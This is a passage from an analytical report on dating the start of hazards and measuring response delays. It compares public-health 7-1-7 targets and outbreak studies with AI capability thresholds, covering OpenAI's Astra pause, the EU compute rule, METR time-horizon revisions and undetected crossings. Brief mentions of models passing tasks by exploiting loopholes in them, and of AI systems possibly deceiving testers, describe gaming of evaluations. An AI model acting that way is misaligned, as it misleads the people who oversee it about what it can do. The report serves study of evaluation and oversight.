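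The Hugging Face incident makes the short delays harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company first introduced strict controls on training and testing because of the incident, then tightened them when it realised what Astra might be able to do. OpenAI told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. But some of the work was already under way on 6 August, so the company would probably have taken longer to respond without the incident.

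The choice of start date also affects when OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model, which its framework requires until it has specified adequate safeguards. If this duty begins when OpenAI cannot rule out that a model is Critical, it began on 6 August. OpenAI acted partly in line with that reading when it paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter controls. It had also held back large training runs for future versions of the model, and it restarted the biggest on 28 August, once new requirements were in place.

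If the duty began only at the designation, it began on 1 September, four days after that restart. A halt starting then could not have protected anyone during the weeks when the company was least sure of its controls. Under a confirmation rule, a developer could keep training a dangerous model for as long as the tests took.

### A legal clock that starts with computing power

The European Union's AI Act bases its start date on the amount of computation used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this criterion, or of learning that it will.

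Suppose a company trains a model at 2 × 10^23 operations a day. Training passes 10^25 operations on day 50, so counting from that day, the notice is due by day 64. But if the company planned an 80-day run, it knew at the start that the total would be 1.6 × 10^25, and the notice is due by day 14 at the latest.

The words about knowing in advance prevent a provider from waiting for the exact day of the crossing. They also require some judgement about when the provider knew the crossing would happen. This should be easier to settle than when a nurse first suspected an infection, because providers have to reserve chips and budgets for a large run, and those decisions leave records.

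The rule's weakness is that computation is only a rough guide to ability. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities without as much training as before. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints had different results on the same simulated attack, but a rule based on a fixed computation threshold would give them the same start date unless only the newer one exceeded it. The EU date is therefore a good start for measuring whether a company told the regulator promptly, but not how quickly it responded to a particular danger.

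To date the start of a gain in AI capability, outsiders still depend largely on dates that the companies define. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, has proposed the idea of an "adaptation buffer", the time between a new ability's arrival in the most advanced models and its spread to models that almost anyone can get. During the buffer, only a few companies control access, and the rest of society can prepare, for instance by repairing flaws in widely used software.

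Unlike a response delay, the buffer ends at a deadline that other developers set, so the number of days lost before people start to prepare matters as much as the buffer's total length. Anthropic appears to have had this in mind with Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, it announced the model together with an initiative worth over $100 million to secure the world's most critical software.

Estimates from 2024 and 2025 put the best open models about three months to a year behind the most advanced ones, depending on what the researchers compared. The table shows when the buffer for Mythos Preview would end at each extreme.

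| Start of the buffer | Ends after a three-month lag | Ends after a one-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use, 24 February 2026 | 24 May 2026 | 24 February 2027 |
| Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 7 April 2027 |

First internal use is the better start date here, because other developers do not wait for an announcement to improve their own models. The 42 days between internal use and the announcement take up nearly half of the buffer if the lag is three months, and about an eighth if it is a year. A shorter lag makes it more important for a developer to warn the people who maintain important software before telling the public.

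Applying either estimate to cyber ability is a guess, because researchers mostly measure the lag on broad collections of tests. Open models could be closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, or further behind. Dating the end of the buffer would require giving open models the same test, with the same pass mark, used to date the start. For Mythos Preview, that could mean waiting until an open model finishes AISI's 32-step attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts.

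### A 7-1-7 for AI

Nobody appears to have proposed a target like 7-1-7 for gains in AI capability. Applying the three 7-1-7 intervals to Astra helps show what such a target would need.

The detection delay is unknown because OpenAI has not published an emergence date. The earliest date in its account, "over the past few days" before 7 August, is for the tests, not the model. If a public post counts as notification, the notification delay is one day and OpenAI would meet a one-day limit. A stricter rule could require a report to a named authority. On 7 August OpenAI wrote only that it would work with relevant government agencies to test the model.

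The response delay depends on which action counts as the end of the response. OpenAI named five steps on 7 August. It had already introduced internal monitoring, was still tightening security and pausing work, and planned to bring in government testers and advise outside testing partners on security. The delay from the announcement is 21 days if the response ends when the company had its new requirements ready for the large training run, and 27 days if it ends with external monitoring.

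Both would miss a seven-day limit, but that limit was set for outbreaks, and copying it would be arbitrary because AI has no comparable record of past events. A company could also meet the limit by delaying its conclusion until the safeguards were nearly ready. The lack of a list of actions is more urgent, because a developer that writes its own list after finding the danger can also decide when the response is complete.

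The emergence date would be fairly easy to supply. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Those reviews should leave a dated record of when staff first got each model. If developers published that date whenever they announced that a model had crossed a threshold, or that they could not rule out that it had, outsiders could calculate the detection delay.

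## How new tests and new scoring move the date an AI threshold was crossed

A test with a pass mark gives everyone the same start date only while the test stays the same. AI testers regularly add harder tasks, correct their scoring and find better ways to run a model. Any of these can change which model counts as the first to reach a given level, and so move the start date.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has published old and new versions of its figures, so readers can work out how far the dates move.

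### What a time horizon measures

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results:

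chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which that chance is one half. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

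### One threshold, several dates

In January 2026, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 (METR, 2026). It removed 15 tasks and revised 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or models could pass by exploiting a loophole. The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14.

Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 289 minutes on the old suite to 320 on the new one. GPT-5's rose by 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The table shows when a model would first have crossed each of three hypothetical thresholds. The 2025 dates are the months when METR added each model to its chart.

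| Threshold for the 50% horizon | First model over it, old suite | First model over it, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | GPT-4, March 2023 version (5.4 minutes) | A model later than GPT-4's November 2023 version (3.6 minutes) |
| 2 hours | GPT-5, August 2025 (138 minutes) | o3, April 2025 (121 minutes) |
| 3 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 (289 minutes) | GPT-5, August 2025 (214 minutes) |

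The crossing dates for the two longer thresholds moved about four months earlier, and the date for the shortest moved at least eight months later. In January 2026, a regulator who had measured a developer's delay in adding safeguards from the three-hour crossing would have had to add about four months to that delay, without learning anything new about the developer.

The dates changed again in March, when METR removed a penalty from its formula. The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, although the models' answers had not changed, according to a note on METR's modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

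Lowering o3's estimate by 1% puts it back below two hours, and lowering GPT-5's by 16% puts it back below three. After the correction, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-5 could finish tasks that took people three hours. Because that rounded figure is so close to the three-hour threshold, whether GPT-5 or a later model crossed it first deserves little weight.

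### Turning a revised score into time

Because horizons grow by repeated doubling, a revision to a score corresponds to a certain amount of time along the trend:

shift in date = doubling time × log2(old horizon / new horizon)

METR doesn't make this conversion, so these are new calculations from its figures. A 20% cut to a horizon is log2(1 / 0.8) = 0.32 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the trend reaches any given level about 1.3 months later than previously estimated. The increase for Opus 4.5 in January was 0.15 doublings, which moves a crossing about 18 days earlier at the same rate.

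Other scoring choices matter more than the March correction. The effect is clearest for Claude Opus 4.6 because its horizon was close to the longest the suite could measure. METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours, according to Aigazine, then corrected it to 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's note also gives results for the same model under several other reasonable methods. The table converts each result's difference from the corrected figure into calendar time, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

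| Scoring of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Shift in the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| As first published | 14.5 hours | 1.1 months earlier |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 hours | 1.7 months later |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes | 2.6 months later |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 3.0 months later |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes | 4.7 months later |

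The second row is odd because giving the model credit for more passes shortens its horizon. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures makes the curve shallower. A shallower curve puts the 50% point at a longer task length, where there are few long tasks to constrain it. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon is shorter.

The private-task result comes mostly from Opus 4.6's high scores on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the difference is mainly noise from so few tasks. The adjustment in the third row reflects doubts about how long the tasks take people. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and it thinks 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

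All of these results are inside METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which Lee gives as 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. The scoring method is therefore a smaller source of error than the choice of tasks, which METR regards as the main source.

The conversion describes a smooth trend, but thresholds are crossed only when developers produce new models. A 16% revision might move the crossing date by four months, as it could for GPT-5 and the three-hour threshold, or not at all if the first model to cross the threshold was well above it.

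The doubling time also depends on the suite. For models since 2024, it was 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one. A forecast made in January 2026 of when a model would reach 40 hours, a working week, would have been 333 days after Opus 4.5 using the old figures and about 258 days after using the new ones. On the faster trend, the same error in a score shifts the date less. A 20% cut moves it by 63 days at the 196-day doubling time METR found for the whole period since 2019, but by only 29 days at 89.

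### Half the time or four times in five

The choice of success rate moves the crossing date more than any of the revisions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, against 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%. The gap is log2(289 / 27), or 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, models cross a threshold at 80% success nearly 14 months after they cross the same threshold at 50%.

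The gap is nearly the same for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. But the size of the gap depends partly on the fitted curve. When METR counted all the short tasks as passes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, which shrinks the gap to about 2.2 doublings, or less than nine months.

For a danger such as computer break-ins, the 50% rate is the better choice, and even that may be too strict, because an attacker who fails can often try again. AISI treated 3 successes in 10 attempts as evidence that Mythos Preview could complete its simulated attack. But retrying helps only with some tasks. If GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours are typical, retrying could raise the share it eventually completes from half to about two thirds, because it fails a third of the tasks every time.

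The 80% rate makes more sense for a threshold about replacing human workers, since an employer who has to check and redo half the work gains much less. Whoever writes the threshold should choose the rate before seeing any results, because a developer that can choose afterwards can push the crossing date back by a year.

### Tasks with a right answer and tasks without one

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the result, but real work often has neither property. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October.

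On METR's suite, models could do half of all three-hour tasks by about August 2025, but on OpenAI's own work they had not quite reached that level 14 months later. The two figures describe different work, so Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes too far in taking differences like this as proof that METR's chart is badly misleading about what models can do. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models, so even within one company the date a threshold is crossed depends on the type of task.

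The tasks in a test should resemble the danger it is meant to detect. An attack on a computer network either works or fails, so METR's kind of task suits it fairly well. Automating AI research also takes judgement about which problems to work on, so a suite of checkable tasks will probably date that ability too early.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models including GPT-6 Astra can finish checkable tasks that take a person about a week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,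 2026). A threshold of "a week of research work" could therefore have a date in 2026 or no date yet, depending on whether the tasks tested are checkable or open-ended.

People recognise some threshold crossings only in retrospect. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with unusual access to the company studied how much AI was speeding up its work. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that their central estimate was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

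The crossing could still have come at almost any point in the year after October 2025. The estimated acceleration is larger if it includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the date down.

### When better tools reveal an older ability

A model's score also depends on elicitation, which includes the instructions it gets and the software around it. This software, which METR calls a scaffold, gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. Before a full test, METR tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability.

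If someone later finds a better scaffold, the same model may pass a test it used to fail. The crossing date then moves earlier, as the start date of an outbreak does when investigators find an earlier patient.

METR has measured this effect directly once, in January 2026, when it ran five models through the same set of old tasks on two systems, its own and one that AISI developed.

| Model | METR's system | AISI's system | Difference in time at four months per doubling |
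|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 2.5 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 0.3 months |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 1.1 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | 1.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | 0.4 months |

Only GPT-4o and o3 did better on one system than on the other by more than chance would explain, and METR thinks the scaffold was probably the reason. On the new suite, the difference for o3 almost disappeared, at 116 minutes against 119. These effects are fairly small, but competent testers built both scaffolds at around the same time. A year of improvement in tools could well have a larger effect, which this comparison can't measure.

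In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model on 1 March with a measured horizon of three hours, below the developer's threshold of four. On 1 June a programmer publishes a better scaffold. On 1 September a tester runs the model with the new scaffold and measures five hours, and on 10 September the developer switches on stronger safeguards.

| Start of the clock | Delay to the safeguards |
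|---|---|
| Release of the model, 1 March | 193 days |
| Publication of the scaffold, 1 June | 101 days |
| New test result, 1 September | 9 days |

The June date is best for measuring how long people were exposed to the danger, because until then nobody is known to have had both the model and the tools to use it fully. The September date is useful only for measuring how quickly the developer reacts to bad news. Choosing a date for judging the developer is harder, because it could not have used a scaffold that did not exist in March, but it could have expected somebody to build one and repeated the test in June. A rule that requires a new test within, say, 30 days of a major improvement in tools would give the regulator a fair date, 1 July, and a delay of 71 days.

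Retesting or re-scoring can also move a crossing later. METR's reviewers look for and re-score attempts in which a model got its score by exploiting a flaw in the task. GPT-4 crossed the five-minute threshold on the old suite, but its lower result on the new suite would put it below that threshold.

Nobody can retest a model that has been withdrawn. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with an old score, partly because developers no longer offered some of the others. If developers kept older models available to testers, testers could correct the dates years later. Testers can always retest a model that anyone can download, but its developer can't add safeguards to the copies already in use, so a late discovery leaves no response delay to measure.

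### Crossings that nobody detects

These revisions all concern detected crossings. A developer can also cross a threshold without any test showing it, and that crossing is left out of the average delay. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a simple mathematical model of dangerous-capability testing in which this omission makes worse testing look faster.

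One model of AI testing places danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at level 5, and has AI systems climb one level per time step. Each part of the scale has a test sensitivity, the rate at which tests there detect an ability that is present. The estimated danger is the highest level at which any test has detected something, so it can be too low but never too high. With a constant sensitivity of k, the estimate settles about 1/k levels below the true level.

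The lag is the number of steps between the real crossing and the moment when the estimate passes the threshold. The chance of never detecting the crossing is:

chance of missing it = e^−(sensitivity × levels above the threshold, added up over the scale)

Bova and colleagues describe a low-sensitivity case that matches a rate of 0.5 per level. If tests cover all five levels, the sum is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the chance of missing the crossing is e^−2.5, or about 8%. If the testers run out of money for harder tests and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to 41%.

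Bova and colleagues report that the average lag among detected crossings moves the other way, falling from 1.5 steps to 1.27, which looks like an improvement. The table uses the same rates to show what happens to 100 crossings in each case, with numbers rounded.

| | Tests at every level | Few tests above level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected within one step | 39 | 39 |
| Detected after more than one step | 52 | 20 |
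| Never detected | 8 | 41 |
| Average lag of those detected | 1.5 steps | 1.27 steps |

The quick detections are the same in both columns because the tests between levels 5 and 6 are the same. Cutting the harder tests removes only late detections, which had the longest lags. The average lag therefore falls, even though the testers detect fewer crossings and none of them sooner.

If the threshold is raised above the level where testing drops off, the average lag is still about one step, but testers miss more than 80% of crossings. A report that gave only the average would make this system look faster than the one with tests at every level.

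Counting the missed crossings reverses the ranking. If each one counts as a lag of five steps, the length of the scale above the threshold, the average lag is 1.8 steps with full testing and 2.8 with few hard tests. The median lag over all crossings, detected or not, is 1.4 steps with full testing and 2.9 with few hard tests. The median requires no assumed lag for missed crossings, as long as testers detect more than half.

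Cutting tests doesn't always shorten the measured lag. When Bova and colleagues instead put most of the testing above level 6 and little around the threshold, the expected lag grew by about one step. The measured lag misleadingly improves only when the cuts remove late detections, but such cuts are likely, because tests for the most advanced abilities are the hardest to build.

The model assumes that danger has only one dimension, so an AI model can't be ahead in hacking and behind in biology. It also assumes that there are no false alarms, that AI models improve at a steady pace, and that nobody, including the AI models, deceives the testers. Bova and colleagues accept that these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they found it too hard to work out the sensitivity of any real set of tests, so the percentages are only illustrations. The selection effect doesn't depend on the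 percentages, because dropping the slowest cases from any average delay makes it shorter.

Gaps in METR's chart could make a threshold crossing appear later than it was. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its test suite at the time, so for the next six months it could not reliably date a crossing at, say, 24 hours. It had also not measured Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. If one of the unmeasured models was the first to cross a threshold, the chart would attribute the crossing to a later model, and the developer's response delay would look shorter.

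The number of missed crossings is unknown, but testers can estimate it by running older models through newer tests. Suppose they retest 20 models that had passed as safe and find that five were already over the threshold. A developer's average delay for the crossings it caught in time might be ten days, but an evaluator would also want to know about the five, whose delays were already months long when the testers found them.

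## Reporting a delay whose start is uncertain

The developer with a ten-day average and five missed models could publish both facts in one sentence. A report on a gradual hazard usually needs a little more, because people can also dispute when each delay began. Whoever publishes the figure can address this in seven steps, the first of which must happen before the event.

1. Write the start rule in advance. It should name the evidence that starts the clock, the records staff must search, the action that stops the clock and the time limit, if there is one.
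2. Record the first signal and the confirmation separately, each with its date and source.
3. Ask someone other than the responder to date the start, because a responder gains from a late date. For a sample of events, ask two people and publish how often they agree.
4. Give a range, from the latest start that the evidence allows to the earliest, beside the delay under the written rule.
5. Keep every vintage of the start date.
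6. Count the hazards that nobody detected in time.
7. Show whether the verdict changes, by listing which starts meet the time limit and which miss it.

Uganda already uses a form that could record much of this, the 7-1-7 form reproduced in *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, a case study from the border post at Elegu. Staff enter the date of each milestone in one column, and in another they describe what happened and how they determined the date. A reader can then tell whether an emergence date came from a laboratory record or a patient's memory.

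### Dates known only roughly

Staff can often narrow a hazard's start only to a range of dates. Suppose a laboratory tests a river every Monday and finds a toxin on 15 June that was absent on 8 June. If the water company closes its intake on 18 June, the delay was between 3 and 10 days. Publishing only "3 days" would favor the company by assuming the shortest possible delay.

Statisticians call such a date censored. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* lists censoring as one of three problems that researchers have rarely handled correctly when estimating delays. The second is right truncation, in which cases with long delays are missing because those delays had not ended when the data were collected. The third is dynamical bias, which comes from the growth of the epidemic. The paper's checklist uses the incubation period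 as a main example, but its recommendations also apply to other delays.

Dynamical bias could easily affect a fast-growing field such as AI. Suppose half of all hazards take 10 days to detect and half take 100, so the true average is 55 days. If the number of new hazards doubles every 90 days, twice as many began 10 days ago as 100 days ago. Among the hazards detected today, quick detections will therefore outnumber slow ones two to one, and the average delay will be 40 days. An evaluator can avoid this bias by grouping hazards by when they started and waiting until the slow ones have had time to be detected.

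### One AI record with four delays

In this invented example, an AI developer writes its rule in December. The clock starts at the first test in which a model reaches the pass mark, if a second run repeats the result. The developer must have stronger safeguards in place within 45 days of that first test.

A tester records the first suggestive result on 1 March, and a repeat run gives the same result on 20 March. The developer declares on 15 April that the model has reached the threshold, and switches on safeguards for all its models on 1 May. In June an outside laboratory retests older models and finds that one released on 10 January also passes.

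| Start of the clock | Date | Delay to safeguards | Doublings, at four months each | Within 45 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the earlier model | 10 January | 111 days | 0.9 | No |
| First suggestive test | 1 March | 61 days | 0.5 | No |
| Repeated result | 20 March | 42 days | 0.3 | Yes |
| Declaration | 15 April | 16 days | 0.1 | Yes |

The developer could publish the result like this: "The delay under our rule was 61 days, which exceeded our 45-day limit. Other start dates give delays from 16 days to at least 111, and we would have met the limit only by counting from 20 March or later." Without the December rule, the developer could have chosen afterwards to count from the declaration and reported a delay of 16 days.

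The upper end is "at least" 111 days because the January model had the ability before its release, and an older model might pass too. The laboratory could check this by retesting older models until it found one that failed.

The January model also belongs in the count of crossings missed at the time, because people had been using it for 50 days before anyone saw a sign of the ability. If the developer tested the model properly in January with the tools of the time, it doesn't deserve blame for those 50 days, and 61 days is the fair figure for judging it. If it skipped the test, 111 days is fairer.

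The choice of start affects the result here only because the limit falls between 16 and 111 days. The developer would have missed a 14-day limit from every start in the table and met a 120-day limit from every one. An evaluator who sees early that every start gives the same result doesn't need to settle the exact date.

### Delays in doublings

The fourth column of the table gives each delay divided by the doubling time. Four months is about 122 days, so 111 days is 111 / 122, or about 0.9 doublings. Anything that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2^0.9, or about 1.9, in 111 days.

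This unit allows comparisons between hazards that grow at different speeds. An outbreak that doubles every week also grows by a factor of 1.9 in just over six days. Measured in days, that delay looks much better than one of 111 days, but both hazards grew by the same factor.

The accuracy of the conversion depends on the doubling time. The 111-day delay is 1.2 doublings using METR's estimate of 89 days for models since 2024, but 0.6 using its estimate of 196 days for the period since 2019. A particular danger may also grow faster or slower than METR's time horizons. Reports should therefore always give the delay in days as well, along with the doubling time used.

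### How far the hazard had grown

An evaluator can avoid dating the start of an outbreak by measuring how large it was when somebody noticed it. In the malaria example, the detection delay ranged from 2 to 16 days depending on the rule, but the response team's count of 292 cases over four weeks was the same under every rule.

In *Association between delayed outbreak identification and SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality*, Brown, Buchan and colleagues (2024) applied a measure of this kind to care homes in Ontario, Canada, between March and November 2020. They counted infectious resident-days, ending on the day of the outbreak's first positive test result. Each infected resident adds one for each day from two days before falling ill until eight days after, or until they go to hospital or die, if that is sooner.

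Suppose that in each of two homes the first resident falls ill on 1 May and the first positive result comes on 5 May. In the first home nobody else is ill, so the count is 7, one for each day from 29 April to 5 May. In the second, another resident falls ill on 3 May and a third on 4 May, which adds 5 and 4 for a total of 16. The delay from the first illness is four days in both homes, but the second has a much bigger problem.

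The count is also less sensitive to a missed first case. If investigators discover that another resident of the second home was ill on 20 April and recovered, the delay increases from 4 days to 15, but the count rises by no more than ten, the maximum one person can add.

Brown and colleagues classed an outbreak as late if the count had reached three, which happens on the day the first infected resident falls ill. By this standard, homes identified 36.4% of 632 outbreaks late. Over the next 30 days, 10.3% of the residents still at risk in those outbreaks became infected, compared with 3.3% in the others. Death rates were 3.2% in the late group and 0.9% in the others. After adjustment for 12 characteristics, including crowding and infection rates in the surrounding area, the odds of infection were 2.9 times as high in the late group.

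That ratio probably overstates what faster testing would achieve. A virus that spreads quickly through a home will have infected more residents by the first positive result, even if staff test promptly, and will keep spreading quickly afterwards. Some of the later cases must also have been infected before that result came back. This may be why the ratio was higher over the first 14 days (4.5) than over the whole outbreak (2.2).

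Brown and colleagues also lacked data on most of the control measures that homes took after identifying an outbreak. They estimated that early identification everywhere would have prevented 29% of cases and 31% of deaths, but accepted that homes may not have been able to identify outbreaks early when tests were scarce.

The measure needs a date of illness for every infected resident, but not a date for the start of the outbreak. For residents without symptoms, the researchers used the day staff took the sample. A one-day error can matter, because a home with one infected resident changes from "early" to "late" if its response falls on the day of the illness instead of the day before. They left out infected staff because a home that was bad at finding infections among its staff would have had a lower count and appeared to respond faster.

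### Forecasting the size at detection

People who design a monitoring programme can estimate how large a hazard will be when they find it, before any event has happened. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* gives a formula for the prevalence, or infected share of a population, at first detection. The average is:

average prevalence at first detection = r × e^(rλ) / (Se × N / Δ)

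Here r is the growth rate per day, λ is the lag in days before an infection becomes detectable, Se is the share of detectable infections that the test finds, and the programme tests N samples every Δ days.

A disease that grows by 5% a day doubles about every 14 days. If the lag is also 14 days, the programme tests 100 samples a week and the test finds 80% of detectable infections, the average prevalence at first detection is 0.9%. One time in 20, prevalence will exceed 2.6%. Removing the lag would halve both figures, as would doubling the number of samples, so planners can compare the cost of a faster test with the cost of more sampling.

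*Using ‘sentinel’ plants to improve early detection of invasive plant pathogens* uses simulation for the same purpose. The researchers simulated many epidemics in a crop, ran the same inspection schedule on each, and averaged the prevalence at discovery. They did not count infections among the sentinels, the extra plants that help inspectors notice the disease, because growers mainly care about damage to the crop.

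Both methods require a growth rate but not a start date. Planners have to take the rate from past outbreaks, whose early cases had to be reconstructed.

A similar measure would work for AI abilities that have a continuous scale. Suppose a threshold is a time horizon of four hours, and the developer's best model has a measured horizon of seven hours on the day the safeguards start. The ability is log2(7 / 4), or 0.8 doublings, past the threshold, and nobody needs to know when it crossed. The figure still depends on the scoring, and a correction that cut the model's horizon by 20% would reduce it to 0.5 doublings. A pass/fail test can't supply this measure.

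### The share of the outbreak still to come

In their study of influenza and media reports, Ganser and colleagues counted alerts within two weeks of each outbreak's start and also calculated what share of the outbreak's duration remained when the system detected it. An outbreak that the system never detected can count as zero on this second measure, so it stays in the average.

By this measure, a system called HealthMap detected outbreaks in the United States with 94% of their duration remaining, and outbreaks in India with 50% remaining. WHO's system, EIOS, scored below 50% in 15 of the 24 countries. Its typical alert in those countries came more than halfway through the outbreak, when health officials probably already knew about it.

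The share of a hazard's duration that remains at detection still depends on the start date, though less than the delay does. If a system detects a ten-week outbreak after three weeks, 70% of the outbreak remains. Moving the start two weeks earlier raises the delay from three weeks to five but lowers the share only to 58%.

The measure also needs an end date, so it can't be calculated until the outbreak is over. Ganser and colleagues dated the start and end afterwards by applying a change-point method to laboratory counts. A good response can lower the score. If officials detect an outbreak on day 10 and it lasts 100 days, 90% of it remained at detection, but if they bring it under control by day 20, only 50% remained. This matters little for seasonal influenza, which officials rarely cut short, but it would lower the scores of the best responses to Ebola. The measure can't be used for AI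 capabilities, which have no end date.

### A limit that becomes too long

A time limit can be sensible when officials write it and too generous two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how this could happen, using a mathematical model of two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI when one is six months ahead. If the country that is behind secretly breaks the agreement at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Much of its early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

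Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. A programme that starts 12 months into the pause takes 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts 24 months in takes 5.7 months, although the visible gap has not changed.

Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find a breach within a year. If a breach occurs in month 12 and they find it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the country that cheated has already been ahead for about six weeks. Gan suggests a standard that changes with the date, an earlier end to the pause, or additional safeguards. For example, a limit of half the catch-up time would fall from 6 months at the start to 4.3 months after one year and 2.9 after two.

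Stating the limit in doublings of computing power would not solve this problem. Computing power doubles every six months throughout the model, so a limit of one doubling would always be six months, even as the catch-up time falls by more than half.

The exact dates in the model deserve little weight because they rest on assumed values for what each country gains and loses. Gan calculates that the two countries would be willing to pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9, but halving the cost of monitoring extends the date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. It also matters whether being overtaken during the pause is decisive. In the same calculations, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced level first.

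The argument for a shrinking limit is stronger, because it requires only that more computing power speeds up secret research. The limit for a developer's safeguards would also need to shrink if open models started to catch up more quickly, because a limit based on the old lag would be too long.

### Rough dates and staff time

People who use 7-1-7 could reasonably object that they don't need most of these steps. The 7-1-7 Alliance says the approach is ultimately meant to improve performance by finding and removing bottlenecks. The Thai staff who traced a late detection to aid workers' reporting would have found the same problem even if their start date had been wrong by two days.

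The Alliance's advice on missing dates applies here. If nobody knows when staff completed a response action, they should estimate the date from the available data. If they can't, they should use the latest known completion date and document the gap. If the undated action came last, the response will look faster than it was, but documenting the gap may lead to better records.

This is a good defence of rough dates when a district reviews its own work, but a weaker one when a ministry or donor compares districts. The Alliance itself advises caution when comparing places on a small number of events, because some diseases are easier to detect quickly than others. An uncertain start date is another reason for caution, and readers can take it into account only if they see the range.

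Staff time is a more serious objection. Watakulsin and colleagues report that in Thailand, regional staff search event reports, investigation reports and laboratory results for the key dates and enter them by hand. Consultants then check at least 25% of events. The ministry chose that share to avoid overburdening the consultants, who do the checks on top of their routine work.

The 1,435 Thai events over 18 months come to about six a month for each of the 13 regions. If recording a second start date took 20 minutes, each region would spend about two hours a month on it. Having a second person date every event from the original records would take much longer, because finding time zero in one sepsis record can take several hours. A sensible compromise is to record the first signal and the confirmation for every event, and to ask for an independent date and a range only for the quarter of events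 that consultants already check.

Events that affect payments or penalties should go through all seven steps. AI threshold crossings should too, because a developer is likely to have only a few a year.

### Whether faster responses lead to better outcomes

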